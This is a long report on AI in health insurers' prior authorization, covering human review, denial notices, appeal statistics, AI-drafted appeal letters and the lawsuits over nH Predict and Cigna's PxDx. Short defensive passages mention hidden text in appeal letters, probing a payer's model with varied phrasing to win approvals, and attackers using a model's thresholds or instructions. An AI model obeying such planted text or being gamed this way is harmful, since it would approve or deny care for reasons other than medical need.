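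These concerns don't establish how often reviewers defer to AI or how long they spend on a case. Mello and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence about how well insurers' AI tools work. An assessor can start by comparing clinicians' working hours with the number of denials. At 20 minutes a file, the 20,000 or so denials that two WISeR contractors issued in the first three months would have taken nearly 6,700 hours, or about 13 clinicians working full time on nothing else. If a payer's rosters show far fewer hours than its denials would need, its clinicians can't have read the records, though sufficient hours wouldn't prove that they had.

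### Measures that make review count

The most direct remedy is to control what the clinician sees and when. Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without seeing an AI-made summary of the file or a recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. A milder version would let the clinician use the model to find pages but hide its conclusions at first. In the stimulator case, the clinician would open the original trial report and the psychological evaluation, enter the pain scores and the screening date, and only then see the model's entries. Someone would have to resolve any differences before the payer decides.

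Software can enforce a minimum level of review by refusing to release a denial until the clinician has opened the pages the denial depends on. If the reason for the denial is a missing document, the clinician should have to look through the whole file, including any page the software marked as unreadable. The software's log will show which pages were open and for how long, which can help identify reviews that were too quick. It can't show that the clinician read the pages, and clinicians under pressure will learn to click through them.

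A payer can test a clinician's judgment with a blind second reading, in which another clinician decides from the original file without seeing the model's output or the first decision. If the second clinician would have approved a request that the first denied, the payer should reopen the request as well as record the result. Doctors disagree about difficult cases even without AI, however, so a disagreement doesn't by itself show that the first clinician deferred to the model.

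To distinguish between the two explanations, a payer could take 400 requests that the model recommends denying and hide its recommendation and summary from the clinician for a random half. Suppose clinicians deny 192 of the 200 requests where they see the model's output and 160 of the 200 where they don't. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the output is influencing their decisions. It might be improving them by pointing out facts the clinicians would otherwise have missed. A small panel could judge which decisions were right by reading a sample of files from both halves.

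A payer worried about manipulation should run the same test on approvals as well as denials. Clinicians who readily overrule a denial may still sign whatever the model approves, because approvals rarely bring complaints.

Tracking how often each clinician disagrees with the model takes less work, because the payer only has to count. A rate close to zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and the blind readings help to tell which. The payer shouldn't set a target for disagreement, since clinicians could meet it by overruling the model at random, and it shouldn't penalise those who disagree often before finding out whether they were right. The count also matters for the model's future accuracy, because Mello and colleagues warn that some tools learn from the outputs their users accept. If a tired reviewer approves an error, such a tool can learn it.

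## Explaining denials and handling appeals

The patient and her surgeon see only the notice, even if a clinician reads the whole file and decides carefully. A denial is opaque when the notice omits the coverage condition that the request failed or the evidence for that finding. It is also opaque when the notice leaves out the fact that software read the file, because the patient and surgeon may not think to ask whether the software missed a page.

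A notice can also give a reason that was found only after the decision, and language models make this easy. Suppose a clinician refuses the spinal cord stimulator on Monday because the model's summary lists no psychological evaluation. On Tuesday a second model drafts the letter from the file and the outcome, and it produces a fluent paragraph about the patient going to physical therapy only twice. The paragraph is accurate, but it isn't why the clinician refused. The surgeon spends two weeks collecting therapy records, resubmits, and gets another denial.

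A payer can prevent this by having the clinician record the failed condition and the relevant pages before signing. The drafting model should then receive only that record, not the whole file. An auditor can check that the reason was time-stamped no later than the decision.

### Two notices for the same request

In the invented case, the psychological evaluation is on page 31 of the file, and the scan is too poor to read.

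| | Inadequate notice | Adequate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage condition | "Not medically necessary" | Medicare's stimulator rule requires a psychological screening before the implant |
| Evidence | "Records insufficient" | The payer found no readable screening; page 31 may be one, but the scan is illegible |
| Conditions already met | None listed | Failed earlier treatments, physical screening, and a successful trial electrode |
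| Use of software | Not mentioned | Software searched the file, and a named pain specialist then looked at every page |
| Next step | "You may resubmit" | Send a clear copy of page 31; the rest of the file need not be sent again |

The adequate notice is a few lines longer, and the surgeon's office can act on it the same day. The list of conditions already met also stops the payer from raising a new objection each time, or at least makes it explain why it changed its mind. In this case, the payer could avoid the denial by asking for the page first.

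### What the law requires in a notice

CMS's 2024 interoperability and prior authorization rule, which requires electronic prior authorization, also sets standards for denials. It applies to payers including private Medicare plans, Medicaid and federal marketplace plans, but not to decisions about drugs. Since January 2026, according to a CMS fact sheet (2024), these payers have had to give a specific reason for every denial, whether they send it by portal, fax, email, mail or phone. Except for the marketplace plans, they must also answer urgent requests within 72 hours and other requests within seven calendar days.

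CMS did not define "specific reason". According to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*, the agency only listed things a reason could include, such as a citation to the coverage criteria or an explanation of how the documents were inadequate. A payer could argue that a citation alone is enough. The surgeon would then know which rule her request failed, but not which of the rule's conditions it didn't meet.

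From January 1, 2027, the same payers must also send decisions and reasons electronically, through a connection that the provider's software can query. Heath (2026), in *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, reports an industry survey in which only one in ten payers was completely ready. A payer that rushes to meet the deadline could send blank letters, as contractors did early in the WISeR pilot.

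Employer plans follow older rules under ERISA. eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the current text of the regulation, gives a plan 72 hours to decide an urgent request and 15 days to decide any other request made before treatment, which the plan may extend once by 15 days. If it extends the deadline because information is missing, it must describe what it needs and give the claimant at least 45 days to send it.

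A denial notice must give the specific reasons, the plan provisions behind them, and any further material the patient should supply. If the plan relied on an internal guideline or "other similar criterion", it must either include it or offer a free copy. If the plan found that care was not medically necessary, it must likewise include the clinical explanation or offer it for free. A lawful notice can therefore omit both the criterion and the explanation, which a surgeon most needs, as long as it tells the patient to ask for them. The regulation doesn't require a plan to mention software. A patient could argue that a threshold inside a model is a "similar criterion", but the regulation doesn't settle whether it is.

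Unlike the WISeR pilot, employer plans let patients appeal a denied prior authorization request before treatment. The Department of Labor's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 Rules and Regulations for Administration* (2000) treats a request for prior authorization as a claim, so if the stimulator patient had an employer plan, she could appeal before the operation.

Courts may expect denial letters to include more than the regulation lists. In response to a ruling known as *D.K.*, Reed Smith's *Why 2024 was no better than 2023* (2025) advises insurers to explain why they rejected the treating provider's reasons and to cite the medical records that support the denial. The law firm says most denial letters it has seen fall short of the ruling's standard. It hopes courts will limit the ruling's reach, so it has little reason to exaggerate the letters' faults.

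Some states also have AI disclosure rules. KFF reports that Utah requires companies that use AI in utilization review to disclose this to regulators, network providers, members and the public. A patient can't learn from a general announcement whether software read her own file, but she could from a line in the denial notice.

### Handling the appeal

An appeal should begin with the original file, because a model that missed an evaluation in a bad scan will probably miss it again in the same scan. The reviewer should be someone who took no part in the denial, and should read the pages before any summary, as in a careful first review.

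If a payer finds during an appeal that its first reason for denial was wrong but that another reason justifies it, the payer can't simply substitute the new reason in the final letter. Federal rules on internal appeals, summarized in a notice carried by Tax Notes, require plans and insurers to disclose the evidence they relied on and any new rationale for upholding a denial. This matters when a model drafts the appeal decision, because a model asked to defend a denial can usually find another argument in a long set of notes.

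The appeal letter also comes from outside the insurer, so it needs the same checks for hidden text as the original request. It should not be able to trigger an automatic reversal.

### What the published figures show

The CMS rule also makes payers publish their approval and denial rates each year. They posted the first figures, for 2025, by March 31, 2026. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected them from 14 large insurers that cover about 71 million people in these programmes. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) has fuller data on private Medicare plans. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills that marketplace insurers refused after treatment.

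| Coverage | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Requests before treatment* | | | |
| Private Medicare plans, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
| Private Medicare plans, large insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not published | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, large insurers, 2025 | 14% | Not published | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, large insurers, 2025 | 18% | Not published | 43% |
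| Original Medicare, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| *Bills after treatment* | | | |
| Marketplace plans, in-network claims, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | About a third |

The 2025 rows cover only non-urgent requests, for which the insurers' median response time was about a day in all three markets, far below the legal limits. But insurers publish only a median and an average, so outsiders can't tell how many requests missed the deadline.

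Denial rates for private Medicare plans did not necessarily rise from 7.7% to 12%. The later figure covers only six insurers, and KFF weighted it by members, not requests. In 2024, UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two insurers had the same number of members, their average denial rate would be 8.5% weighted by members but 6.35% weighted by requests.

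The example also shows that a payer can have a low denial rate without being generous. It can lower its rate by requiring approval for routine services that it almost always allows. Exempting reliable providers from this requirement raises its rate, because their easy approvals are no longer counted. Denials per thousand members would be a fairer comparison, but payers don't have to publish the counts needed to calculate it.

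Other gaps make the 2025 figures hard to use. An insurer that reports overturning 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none. No insurer has to break its figures down by service, so one could deny most requests for stimulators without visibly changing its overall rate. KFF could not find the marketplace figures for CVS, and private employers' self-funded plans do not publish any.

Some of this may improve under a proposal that CMS (2026) issued in April. It would make payers publish the number of requests as well as percentages, and the number of denials they upheld on appeal. It would also extend the seven-day and 72-hour limits to marketplace plans and require specific reasons for drug denials. WEDI's *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* reports that in August CMS adopted the proposal's technical standards for data exchange. Later that month, KFF still described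 the new reporting duties as proposals.

The marketplace data on refused bills also include the insurers' reasons, and the most common was "other", at 36%. Administrative problems made up 25% and lack of medical necessity only 5%. KFF's percentages are shares of all the reasons given, and one claim can have several. Still, regulators cannot tell what more than a third of the reported reasons were.

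### What an overturn rate proves

People often cite a high overturn rate as proof that most denials are wrong. Suppose a payer denies 1,000 requests. Providers appeal 100 of them, and the payer reverses 90. The overturn rate is 90%, but the other 900 denials have had no second look. If all of those were correct, the payer wrongly denied 90 requests out of 1,000. If all of them were wrong, it wrongly denied 990:

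lowest possible share = 90 ÷ 1,000 = 9%

highest possible share = (90 + 900) ÷ 1,000 = 99%

The same calculation for private Medicare plans in 2024 gives a range of about 9% to 98%. For denied marketplace claims, the range is 0.1% to 99.8%, because patients appealed only about three in a thousand. The same caution applies to the 90% error rate that plaintiffs allege for UnitedHealth's nH Predict, because they derive it from reversed appeals.

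Even the lower limit holds only if every reversal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked a required document the first time. If 40 of the 90 successful appeals only supplied a missing document, the payer's original decision in those cases was correct given the file it had, and the lower limit falls to 5%. The patient faces the same delay either way, but the difference is essential for judging the model, so a payer should record whether each reversal relied on new evidence or on a new reading of the same evidence.

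The appealed cases are also unlikely to be typical. Providers probably appeal when they expect to win, when the treatment is expensive, or when they have staff to do it, and the last two have little to do with whether the denial was right. An opaque notice can also discourage appeals, since a surgeon who doesn't know why the claim was denied can't judge her chances. In KFF's 2023 survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

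Overturn rates may also depend on the appeal process. When a private Medicare plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in Medicaid managed care or marketplace plans. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives Medicare plans a reason to review the first appeal more carefully. Their higher overturn rate could therefore be due to more careful review rather than worse initial denials.

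A low rate of overturned denials is no more reassuring than a high one. In 2025, Health Care Service Corporation overturned 16% of the marketplace denials that were appealed, and Centene overturned 54%. Health Care Service Corporation may have made better initial decisions, or it may have been slower to admit mistakes.

A payer can narrow the range by reviewing a sample of the denials that nobody appealed. In the example, suppose independent clinicians read a random 200 of the 900 unappealed denials and judge 40 of them wrong. That is 20%, which suggests that about 180 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 90 reversals brings the share of all denials that were wrong to about 27%, plus or minus roughly five percentage points. Reading 200 files at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, which is little work for an estimate that appeal statistics can't provide.

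### Letters and appeals written with AI

Patients and doctors now use language models too. KFF describes tools, some of them free, that write appeals from a patient's records, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. *How AI Can Help You Appeal Health Insurance Denials* (Semuels, 2026), published in *Time*, presents these tools as a way to fight back against insurers that use AI.

The best test so far covers initial authorization requests rather than appeals. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) had three models each write one letter for each of 45 invented patients in five specialties, 135 letters in all. The models received the diagnosis, the treatment and the patient's history, but not the insurer's criteria. Awan and Raza scored each letter out of 12 for clinical accuracy, argument, treatment history, structure, tone, and whether it anticipated the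 insurer's likely objection.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 12 | 11.69 | 11.98 | 11.82 |
| Anticipated the objection (out of 2) | 1.80 | 1.98 | 1.89 |
| Letters with billing codes | 0 of 45 | 22 of 45 | 23 of 45 |
| Letters stating how long approval should last | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| Letters stating the place of service | 0 of 45 | 12 of 45 | 7 of 45 |

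The requests had strong clinical content but weak administrative detail. A request without the right codes can stall no matter how good its argument is. This weakness won't last, because the codes are already in the clinic's software and Awan and Raza propose adding them automatically.

The study measured the quality of the letters, not whether an insurer would approve them. The near-perfect scores suggest that the test was too easy to separate good letters from excellent ones. Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts, but they checked only five letters line by line, and every model had a complete history to work from. They expect more errors when records have gaps, which is the risky case for a payer. If the notes don't record how long physical therapy lasted, a model that writes "six months" has produced a false record, and a busy doctor may sign it unread.

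AI tools that make appeals easier to write will help patients who have good cases and nobody to write for them. They will also change overturn rates. In the example above, suppose the tools bring in 200 more appeals, and the payer reverses its decision in 100 of them. The overturn rate falls from 90% to 63% (190 of 300), although the original decisions are the same. Private Medicare plans handled about 470,000 appeals in 2024. If that number tripled to 1.4 million, the plans would be tempted to have models read the appeals.

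### When persuasion becomes manipulation

A letter that puts the strongest facts first is ordinary advocacy, whoever wrote it. So is one that arranges those facts in the order of the coverage rule, which makes the reviewer's job easier. A useful test is whether the letter would still persuade a reviewer who had read the notes carefully. If the surgeon writes that the trial electrode cut the patient's pain by 55% and the notes show the same average, she has only helped the reviewer find it, but if the 55% is from the best day alone, the letter would persuade only a reviewer who didn't check the notes.

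Wording aimed at software is harder to classify. A company might send thousands of requests for its clients, vary the phrasing, and learn which phrases a payer's model tends to approve, all without hiding or inventing anything. But if two letters with identical facts get different answers, the phrasing has replaced medical need as the reason for approval. It would be difficult to call this fraud, since the company can say it was only learning to write clearly. The payer is partly at fault and partly responsible for the remedy. It can leave such a company little to exploit by taking the decisive facts from the clinic notes and using the letter to find them.

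The payer should judge a letter by its claims, not by whether AI wrote it, because a detector for AI-written text would mostly flag honest doctors who are saving time.

### Whether disclosure helps cheats

Every improvement to a notice also informs dishonest providers. If the payer publishes that a trial electrode must reduce pain by 50%, surgeons learn what to measure, but a dishonest surgeon could also record a 50% reduction that never happened. In the skin graft case, the nurse practitioner allegedly falsified records to fit Medicare's published requirements. Some payers would therefore prefer to disclose less. The strength of their argument depends on whether they want to withhold the criteria, the reasons for a decision, or the workings of the model.

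Keeping criteria secret offers little protection against manipulated documents. The models in Awan and Raza's test usually anticipated the insurer's objection without having seen its rules, so anyone with a chatbot can guess most of those rules. The models did worse where rules were new, varied between insurers or left much to the insurer's discretion, which suggests that secrecy still conceals some criteria. But it conceals them from honest doctors too, and a patient can't contest a standard she has never seen. The law already requires much of this disclosure. Medicare's coverage rules are public, employer plans must supply any criterion they relied on, and from January the payers under the CMS rule must let providers' software look up which documents an approval requires.

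Specific denial reasons carry more risk than vague ones because they show a dishonest provider which fact to change, but they also make that change easier to detect. Suppose the payer denies the stimulator because the trial reduced pain by only 20%, and a week later the same office sends a trial report showing 55%. The new figure may be an honest correction, but the payer has both versions and can ask for the original pain diary or the device maker's record of the trial. If the payer had given only "not medically necessary" as the reason, the provider might have rewritten the whole file, and the change would have been harder to spot. The payer should keep every version and have a person review any resubmission in which a decisive fact has changed.

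A surgeon gains almost nothing from knowing the model's exact instructions, the confidence threshold for automatic approval, or the signs that make software flag a page, but an attacker could use all of them. A payer can reasonably keep these details from providers and the public if someone independent can inspect them. In Texas, for example, the insurance commissioner may audit a company's automated review system at any time, according to KFF.

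A payer can't reasonably keep part of its review confidential when that part is the real reason for a denial. If a payer denies a request because a model scored it 0.31, below the 0.40 cut-off, it can't explain the decision without revealing the score, and the surgeon would learn nothing about her patient from that score. A payer that wants to keep its model confidential therefore has to base each denial on a coverage condition and a page in the record, which it can disclose without revealing anything about the model.

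## What the lawsuits over algorithmic denials demand of insurers

An insurer may be able to keep the workings of its model secret from patients and surgeons, but a court can order it to hand over records of how its staff used the model. Three lawsuits filed in 2023 are testing how far such orders go. In them, patients accuse UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna of letting software make decisions that doctors should have made.

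All three lawsuits are proposed class actions, in which a few patients ask to sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. A judge first has to approve, or "certify", the class, and in every case the arguments over certification run into 2027. None has gone to trial, so most of the public information about how the insurers used the software is allegation.

The suits concern denials that patients could not get anyone to justify. None of them alleges that anyone manipulated the software through a document, and neither of the two programs involved is a language model.

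### What nH Predict predicts

The suits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern nH Predict, a statistical program from naviHealth. It is used for patients in private Medicare plans who have left hospital but still need care, typically in a skilled nursing facility, which is a nursing home with rehabilitation staff. The program compares each new patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to the industry critic Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The estimate can help a nursing home plan a discharge, but the dispute is about what the insurer does when the predicted discharge date arrives and the patient isn't ready to leave.

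Gene Lokken, the lead plaintiff in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, was a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that it did not cover his care after the denial but denies the allegations about nH Predict.

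*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) lists how long UnitedHealth paid for each of the eight patients in the complaint. UnitedHealth never paid for more than about 19 days at a stretch, and one man got no coverage at all. The patients' lawyers call the stories "remarkably similar" and treat the pattern as a sign of one system at work. The pattern is weak evidence by itself, because doctors who apply the same Medicare rules to similar patients could also end coverage in the second or third week.

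A staff target would be stronger evidence. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* cites a STAT report that internal documents showed managers setting a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, clinicians had almost no room to disagree, but if it applied to a team's average, one patient could stay five extra days as long as another left five days early. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the program's output.

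The plaintiffs also cite a 2024 Senate subcommittee report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The company began using nH Predict in July 2019 and bought naviHealth in May 2020. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from the software. UnitedHealth also took on naviHealth's staff and procedures, and the pandemic disrupted nursing homes in the same years.

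The "90% error rate" in press coverage of the case is the plaintiffs' figure for how often appeals succeed, which doesn't measure how many denials were wrong. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures are right, fewer than two denials in a thousand were reversed. The 0.2% is questionable, though, because KFF puts the appeal rate for prior authorization denials in private Medicare plans at 11.5%.

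### Why the case turns on a promise

UnitedHealth calls nH Predict "a guide" and denies that the program makes coverage decisions. When the plaintiffs asked for records of how naviHealth developed it, the company objected that the requests rested on a "faulty premise" about how it is used. The plaintiffs answer that calling an output a recommendation means little if employees may not depart from it. Even if a jury accepted that a physician signed every denial, it could still have to decide whether the physician was free to approve the claim.

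The Medicare Act overrides most state rules for private Medicare plans, so a patient can't simply ask a court to apply a state's standards for fair claims handling. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven counts, including unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, and parts of the other two. He let the plaintiffs continue with what remained of their claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, which every contract carries.

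Those claims survived because of the Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of a member's plan. UnitedHealth's version stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Tunheim reasoned that a court could check whether the company had kept to that statement without ruling on whether Medicare's coverage rules entitled Lokken to a twentieth day. Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of terms in the Evidence of Coverage.

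The case is therefore about who made the decisions, and only indirectly about whether they were good ones. An insurer could lose despite having an accurate program if its physicians merely signed the output, or win despite having a poor one if they read the files and reached their own conclusions. The plaintiffs say they are challenging an alleged failure to make any genuine individual assessment, rather than the medical assessment of one patient.

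If an insurer deleted the word "physicians" from its plan documents, it would weaken a future contract claim, but the federal and state rules on human review would still apply. Members and employers might also notice the deletion. It is safer for an insurer to compare the promise in its plan documents with what its reviewers routinely do, and to change whichever is wrong.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

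UnitedHealth first tried to limit discovery, the stage before trial when the parties exchange evidence. It proposed to start with only the named patients and examine whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in their cases. If it had not, UnitedHealth would ask the court to end the suit. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected the proposal in her September 8 *Order* (2025) because the facts about the named patients overlapped too much with those about everyone else to separate.

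The two sides then fought over seven categories of records. On March 9, 2026, Elkins granted the plaintiffs at least part of what they sought in every category.

| Category | What UnitedHealth must produce | Limits and objections |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Policies, procedures and training on claims for skilled nursing facilities since January 2017, and documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict | Nothing on rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, and no general search for documents on accepted medical standards |
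| Development and use | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, with the names of those involved | No data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines |
| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and on projected savings from those claims | No general figures for revenue, profit or company value |
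| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | No internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline since November 2017 for care coordinators and medical directors who make post-acute recommendations | No disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | UnitedHealth called these irrelevant, and the court disagreed |
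| People behind the notices | Names and phone numbers of employees involved in notices that coverage would end | UnitedHealth objected that thousands of people had taken part |

The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, takes the ruling as a sign that courts may order insurers to disclose the inner workings of these tools. That is true of documents that explain the program, but Elkins was not persuaded that the source code was relevant to a contract claim. The plaintiffs can make much of their case without the code. An email about a missed target is better evidence of whether employees had to follow the program than the formula behind the estimate. Under a different legal theory, such as discrimination, a court might well find the code and the data relevant.

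UnitedHealth wanted discovery to cover only the period from July 2019, when it began using nH Predict. Elkins extended it back to 2017 because the plaintiffs are entitled to compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. An insurer that introduces a reviewing model in 2027 should therefore keep its 2025 training slides and staff scorecards, even though they don't mention a model.

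The company had offered staff incentive records for medical directors only. Elkins added care coordinators, the employees who deal with patients and nursing homes day to day. This could matter because software may influence a decision well before a physician sees it. If a coordinator tells a nursing home on day 3 to plan for discharge on day 17, the date nH Predict gave, everyone prepares for that date. The physician who signs the denial on day 16 may then be following the software's prediction without ever having opened it.

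UnitedHealth won one large exclusion from discovery by submitting a declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict in rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary, so the company does not have to search its records on those facilities. An insurer that can show exactly where it does not use a tool may avoid months of document review.

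Even with these limits, production of the records was slow. The court extended the company's deadline to April 29, then extended it again in May.

### The late defence and the timetable

On August 10, 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator and had approved. Private Medicare plans submit bids to CMS each year that set out how they price their coverage.

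UnitedHealth's defence targets how the plaintiffs want to calculate damages. One of their methods uses a "price premium", the extra amount that members paid for a plan with physician review when, they allege, they got something worth less. In an invented example, a difference of $5 a month for a million members would bring damages to $60 million a year, and members who never had a denial would share in them. Alternatively, the plaintiffs seek compensation for the breach itself, which could require examining more closely what each patient lost. The price premium is easier to apply to a whole class, so UnitedHealth has good reason to attack it.

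The patients' lawyers argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that UnitedHealth was too late to change its answer. The deadline had passed more than a year earlier, they had disclosed the price-premium theory in July 2024, and UnitedHealth had told them about the defence in May 2026 but did not file until August. UnitedHealth replied that it had not understood the theory well enough before. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), Elkins sided with the company at a hearing on September 1 and gave the plaintiffs another month for their expert reports.

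Her ruling lets UnitedHealth raise the defence but does not decide whether it works. The plaintiffs point to an earlier Minnesota insurance case in which the doctrine failed because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the regulator. Much may therefore depend on what UnitedHealth told CMS about its review of post-acute care. An insurer that hopes to rely on a regulator's approval needs a record of what it disclosed about its software and when.

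The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, set deadlines of December 31, 2026 for the class-certification motion, April 2027 for the plaintiffs' final brief on certification, and December 6, 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Both sides had to propose new dates after the September hearing. Georgetown Law, which tracks the case, lists another scheduling order on September 18, so the later deadlines have probably moved. Its list showed no ruling by mid-October on the class or on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise, and the central allegation remains unproven in December 2026.

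### Humana and the duty to tell members

*Barrows v. Humana* began in a federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. It also concerns nH Predict, and JD Supra reports the same allegations of a 90% success rate on appeal and a 0.2% appeal rate. These figures are a reason for caution because they are identical in suits against two different companies, which suggests that neither number comes from the insurer's own appeals data.

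Humana disputes the allegations in more detail than UnitedHealth does. In a joint planning document, the *Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), Humana calls them "categorically false" and says physician medical directors made every decision to deny post-acute care, patient by patient, using only Medicare's coverage criteria.

The plaintiffs suing Humana won a broader ruling than those in Minnesota. In August 2025, Judge Rebecca Grady Jennings held that the Medicare Act did not displace their claims for fraud, unjust enrichment, breach of contract or breach of good faith, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025). The claims rest on Humana's alleged failure to tell members that it used AI software in coverage decisions. Six months earlier, Judge Tunheim in Minnesota had dismissed an unjust enrichment claim over the same program. Neither ruling binds the other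 judge, so for now an insurer's exposure depends partly on where a patient sues.

The fraud claim also widens what an insurer has to check. Under a contract theory, a lawyer can compare one document with the review process. If failing to mention software can amount to fraud, the brochures, website and call-centre script matter too. A plan with an accurate Evidence of Coverage could still face a claim that its advertising misled members.

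Humana also argues that the claims are "fundamentally incompatible with class certification" and that a nationwide class would probably include millions of people. The certification argument depends on the same factual dispute. A class is hard to justify if physicians judged each patient separately, because a court would then have to examine each denial separately, but if the program dictated the outcome, the central question is the same for every patient. Evidence of how reviewers worked will therefore matter at the certification stage, long before a trial.

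The parties agreed in the summer to a sixteen-week delay. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026) of July 16, the class-certification motion was due on October 15, 2026. Humana's response is due on January 13, 2027, and the plaintiffs' reply on April 13. The plaintiffs also agreed, as part of the deal, to let Humana add a defence to its answer, avoiding the kind of dispute that occurred in Minnesota.

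### Cigna and the signature in bulk

*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in California in July 2023, concerns a much simpler program called PxDx, which compares the procedure code on a bill with the diagnosis codes Cigna accepts for that procedure. Suppose a clinic bills for a nerve test with a diagnosis code that isn't on Cigna's list for that test. The plaintiffs allege that the software would group the claim with others like it, and that a doctor would then deny the whole batch without reading the patients' records.

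Potter, summarizing the complaint, puts the alleged pace at about one denial a second. At that rate, a doctor could sign 3,600 denials in an hour. Spending even two minutes on each would take three 40-hour weeks. If the figure is accurate, the doctor can't have considered any patient's circumstances.

A result from a program like PxDx is easy to explain, because the insurer can name the two codes that didn't match. Using such a program can also be sensible, since many mismatches are clerical errors, the bill may be small, and a doctor who reads the whole record may have nothing to add. The insurer could send the clinic a notice about the codes and invite a correction. The legal trouble starts when it presents the result as a physician's judgment that the care was unnecessary. PxDx is the simplest program in these suits, and it has drawn the starkest allegation about a lack of human review,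 so an auditor shouldn't assume that only advanced AI creates this risk.

Cigna is contesting the suit. By August 2026, the remaining plaintiffs were Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch. In their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), they and Cigna asked the court to push back a schedule that had called for fact depositions by the end of September and complete briefing on class certification by February 2027. The court had already extended interim deadlines in May. Neither the request nor the extension settles whether the batch denials were lawful.

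### Records an insurer should be able to produce

No court has issued a general list of records that insurers must keep about their software, and the March order binds only the parties in *Lokken*. But the disputes in that case show fairly precisely what a plaintiff will ask for. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, attribute the broad discovery to UnitedHealth's plan materials, which stated that clinicians would decide. Most health insurers say something similar, so they can expect similar requests.

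| Record | Question it should answer |
|---|---|
| Purpose of the tool, including any business case | Did the insurer buy it to help reviewers, to cut spending, or both? |
| Versions, with dates and places of use | Which version handled this patient's file, and which services never went through it? |
| Policies and training, from before and after the launch | What did employees have to do differently? |
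| Targets, bonuses, evaluations and discipline | What happened to someone who disagreed with the tool? |
| Minutes and membership of the oversight body | Who knew of problems, and what did they change? |
| The people involved in each denial | Who prepared the case, who signed it, and could that person have approved it? |
| What each of them read | Did the signer open the record, a summary, or only a list of claims? |
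| Statements to members and regulators, by year | What had the insurer promised at the time? |

Several of these records are hard to reconstruct later. When the plaintiffs asked who had taken part in issuing notices, UnitedHealth answered that thousands of current and former employees had. An insurer can answer the same request with a database query if its claims system stores a name and a role for every step.

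Showing what the reviewer read requires the most planning. For a denied spinal cord stimulator request, an insurer should be able to produce timestamped records of the file as it arrived, the text the reviewing model received, the model's output, the pages the clinician opened, and the reason the clinician entered. If the output came at 14:02 and the clinician signed at 14:03 without opening the psychological evaluation, the record supports the patient. The insurer has a stronger defense if the record shows that the clinician spent 18 minutes in the notes and corrected one of the model's entries, which a general policy on human review cannot show.

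Reconstructing a denial is harder with a language model than it was with nH Predict. A statistical program turns a fixed set of fields into a number, so an insurer that saved the field values and the program version can usually run it again. A language model may give a different answer to the same file on a second run, and its supplier may have retired the version by the time a lawsuit reaches discovery. The insurer therefore has to save the original output. It should also save the exact instructions the model received, because an instruction such as "list reasons to deny" could matter as much in court as a 1% target.

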